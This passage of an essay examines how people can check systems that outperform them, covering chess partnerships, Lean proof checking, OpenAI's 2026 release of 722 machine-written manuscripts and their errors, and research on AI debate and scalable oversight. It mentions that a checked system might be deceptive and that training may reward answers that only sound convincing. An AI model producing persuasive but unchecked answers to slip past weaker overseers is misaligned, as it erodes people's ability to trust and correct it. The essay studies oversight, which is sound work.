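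Voters can use the power to dismiss, however, only if they know that something has gone wrong. They notice when the village bus stops running, but a government that takes a 1% risk of nuclear war every year will usually look like one that takes none. Nuclear policy may be beyond this remedy altogether. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear strategy is not sufficiently compatible with democracy on any view of what it requires.

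Voting out a government also does little for small groups. The people convicted on Horizon evidence were roughly one in 50,000 voters. Even if all of them and their families had voted against the government, no minister would have noticed. They needed a court, a few experts and the records. Only a few people had to judge the software, but hundreds of postmasters had to be willing to insist that it was wrong.

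Dahl offers a standard that fits these cases better than either extreme. Citizens should be able to judge an issue themselves or judge "the terms on which they may safely delegate" it. For a computer program that handles benefits, those terms might include who tests it, whether the tests are public, and who can order it to stop. Voters can ask these questions without knowing how to program, but they need enough confidence to reject "the computer says so" as an answer. This is closer to what Nelson wanted than to Perlis's course, and schools could probably teach it to most people.

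This approach still requires a fairly large number of real judges. For example, a country with 20,000 systems that can seriously harm people would need 100,000 reviewers if it wanted five independent reviewers for each system and each reviewer could properly handle only one. They would have to know enough about fields such as medicine, benefits and accounting to recognise a wrong answer. A group of 100,000 is a tiny part of the population, but far larger than Snow's handful or the extra scientists he wanted in government. The reviewers would also have to learn and practise their work in different ways, because reviewers who all learned from the same program would tend to miss the same mistakes.

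## Chess and mathematics: checking machines that outperform their checkers

Human checks are hardest to apply to a system that outperforms every person who could review it. Chess players have had such systems for about twenty years, and mathematicians may be starting to get them.

### Chess partners

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both men could consult a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

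In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill in coaching the programs to look deeply into the right positions. The amateurs contributed something useful without being better at chess than their programs or their opponents.

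The programs then pulled much further ahead. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent can expect this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}.$$

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, peaked at 2,882, and computer rating lists put the best programs at around 3,600. With a gap of 700 rating points, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. People and programs get their ratings from different opponents, so the comparison is rough.

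A human partner who is much weaker than a chess program can still help it if most of his overrides are right, as with the doctors and their diagnostic programs. He might know that the program misjudges blocked positions. As programs lost such weaknesses, partners had fewer good reasons to override them.

Most accounts say that human partners stopped making chess programs stronger sometime in the 2010s, but the evidence for any particular year is poor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and computers won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. If the two sides had been equally strong and equally numerous, the teams would still have won at least 53 of those 95 games about 15% of the time. The entrants also used different hardware, so faster computers may have decided some of the games.

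Draws make it harder to tell whether a human partner still helps. If a partner added 10 rating points and 90% of games between strong entrants ended in draws, it would take nearly 500 games against the same program to distinguish his contribution from luck, far more than a team plays in one tournament. Correspondence players, who are allowed to use computers and can take days over a move, often believe that they still contribute something. They could be right, since nearly all their top-level games end in draws and a small contribution would not show in the results. It is safer to say that a human partner's help became too small to measure than that it ended in a given year.

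### How a computer checks a proof

At the end of a chess game anyone can see who won, even without understanding the moves. A mathematical proof has no such ending, and for centuries mathematicians have relied on other mathematicians to read it. A proof checker is a program that does part of this reading. The best known is Lean, in which a very small theorem looks like this:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
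```

The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after that sign. Here the proof is `rfl`, which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. Lean builds whole numbers from zero and "the next number after", and it defines addition by two rules:

- $n + 0$ is $n$.
- $n$ plus the next number after $m$ is the next number after $n + m$.

Since 2 is the number after 1, the second rule turns $2+2$ into the number after $2+1$. Applying it again gives the number two places after $2+0$. The first rule makes $2+0$ equal to 2, and two places after 2 is 4. If somebody changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the theorem.

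A research proof may take many thousands of lines, but Lean reduces it to steps that a small core program, the kernel, checks against a fixed list of rules. The kernel can check a proof it could not have found, because checking is often much easier than finding. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$. A weak checker can therefore be reliable even if the system that wrote the proof is far more capable, prone to error or deceptive.

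### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems (*OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, The Free Press Journal). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of these families and special cases for another 27%. The model therefore failed on most of the problems, but no human mathematician could have produced results across so many fields.

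OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, about 42%. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems and promised to fix them quickly.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the faults. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI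 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, were known to be faulty, but that is a minimum because hardly anyone had read most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without Lean versions.

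Independent confirmation has been much slower than refutation. A reader can refute a proof by finding one wrong sign, but has to follow the whole argument to confirm it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. He expected acceptance to take time. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University was more excited about a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) he says that a human who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". He was judging the result's importance, and somebody still has to check the proof.

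The amount of reading is an obstacle. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years for one person. OpenAI put the average computing used for a result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians can wait, however, because an unread proof does no harm until somebody relies on it. The machines Wiener feared would act before people could respond.

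Some of the writing is also very bad. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and thought that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin". She also asked a released OpenAI model about one of the high-profile results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. Either the new model had made a mistake or the older one had failed to follow a correct proof, and the older model's answer alone doesn't show which.

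### What Lean leaves to people

A Lean proof would settle whether that result follows from the rules, but somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release.

Even simple statements can contain mistakes that Lean does not catch. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining $n$ as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, counting zero as a whole number. There is no such $n$, because every whole number is itself plus zero. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. So Lean sets $n$ to 0, calculates $r = 1/(n+1) = 1$, and accepts a proof that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. Every step is valid, but the theorem is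 about a number that the author wrongly believed to exist.

The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. In another of their examples, a user wants to show that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$, but wrongly factorises it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ the polynomial equals 1, but the user's version gives $-1$. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Lean accepts this proof even though the user's argument is wrong.

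Something similar happened with OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and published a Lean proof alongside the paper. Bastounis and his co-authors compared the two and found that one estimate in the paper controls a solution using four more derivatives (rates of change) of a function than the solution itself has, while the Lean version needs five. The paper's estimate is therefore stronger than the one proved in Lean, though they do not say that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does describe a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

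This mismatch may not matter for the prize question, but it could mislead a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate in other work and assumes that Lean has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could always tell whether a mathematical text makes enough sense to have a faithful translation. A person who follows a fixed procedure is subject to the same limit, so the proof does not show that human reviewers would succeed where machines fail.

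Lean also does not test whether a result is new or worth having. In August, OpenAI had released ten results, all with Lean proofs, and Scientific American reported that experts complained that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Some of the October questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. In their view, a correct proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians only part of what they want from a proof.

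### Debates before a weaker judge

Few subjects have a proof checker like Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a substitute in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

One version of the idea works like a search for a faulty link in a chain. Suppose that a false answer comes from a calculation of 1,024 steps, too long for the judge to follow:

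1. The judge asks the system defending the answer for its result after 512 steps.
2. The opponent says whether that result is already wrong. If it is, the mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second.
3. They repeat this with the faulty half, and after ten rounds only one step is left.
4. The judge checks that step.

The judge has caught a much stronger system's mistake by checking one line, but this works only if the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it once the disagreement is narrow enough.

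*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Two copies of a language model read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

| Judges | Right without a debate | Right with a debate |
|---|---:|---:|
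| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

The gains are large, but these judges lacked information and not necessarily ability, since most of the people could have answered the questions by reading the story. The verified quotations also gave them some limited certainty, much as Lean does. Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The results were mixed when the judge had the same material but was less capable, as a person checking a superhuman system would be.

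In a 2025 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Those who heard two AI systems argue were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate than those who consulted one system, which might be arguing for the wrong side. This comparison does not show how well people would have done by looking the claims up.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues used ratings like those in chess. They had language models of different strengths play four oversight games, then fitted curves to the results to estimate how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. The estimates were 51.7% for debate and 10% for finding a flaw planted in computer code. These figures are projections, not observed rates, and success became rarer as the gap widened. Debate may make a weak judge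 considerably better but still far too unreliable for important decisions.

### Which decisions can anyone verify?

Some important decisions resemble mathematics in that someone can check the answer with little effort before acting on it. A hospital can confirm that a proposed staff rota gives every nurse her legal rest, even if nobody there understands the program that produced it. An engineer can sometimes prove that a circuit meets its specification. A benefits office can check a debt against fortnightly payslips.

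Snow's cardinal choices, on which a country's survival may depend, are at the other extreme, but people can still verify parts of them. People could check the multiplication and the assumed accuracy in Lindemann's bombing paper. But they could only find out whether losing their homes would break the Germans' spirit by bombing them, and no observation could settle whether Britain ought to aim at working-class houses.

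A superhuman adviser would be easiest to check on the multiplication and hardest to check on the last two questions, where bad advice could do the most harm. Its record on other questions would be some evidence in its favour. But developers can train a system on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, whereas on questions that nobody can verify they may end up rewarding answers that are merely convincing. A record on cardinal choices themselves would take too long to build up. Even a system with an error rate of 22% would have a one in twenty chance of advising on twelve such choices without an error.

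Even when a decision resembles mathematics, its formal specification can be wrong. A programmer could have proved in Lean that Robodebt's software calculated its averages correctly, but those averages were not a lawful basis for the debts. The proof would only have made the false debts look more certain.

### A formality, or a move to aims

Some expect human checks on very capable systems to become a formality. If a reviewer's overrides are usually wrong, a sensible organisation will discourage them. Reviewers who never override lose practice, and competitors gain speed by skipping the review. Eventually, someone signs only because the law requires a signature. Chess offers some support for this view, since nobody now asks a grandmaster to approve a computer's moves.

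The other expectation is that people will stop checking individual answers and check aims and standards instead. They would decide which problems matter, what a formal statement must express, and what evidence a company must publish. Chess supports this view too, because people still write the rules even though computers play far better, and playing well does not entitle a program to change them.

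This division of work is less secure than it sounds, because machines can also help with the standards. The Navier–Stokes comparison describes checking the two proofs by hand as delicate and very slow, but GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in the suspect estimate in under four minutes once it was told where to look. A later system might not need to be told, and people would then have little reason, on grounds of accuracy, to compare statements themselves. The choice of aims is different because, as Dahl argued, skill at forecasting does not qualify anyone to decide which risks other people should run.

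Moving to standards also requires the power to enforce them, which mathematicians have so far lacked. On 29 September 2026 an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton recommended that companies publish important results with references, details of how they were obtained, and formal proofs where possible. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that scientists cannot use. OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of its advice on presentation, but a week later it published the 722 manuscripts and said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

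On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another million-dollar problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of the Yang–Mills theory in particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Other mathematicians cannot judge the proof by any standard until the committee releases it. Still, it may be responsible to look for mistakes before publishing, and journals also ask a few experts to read papers in confidence.
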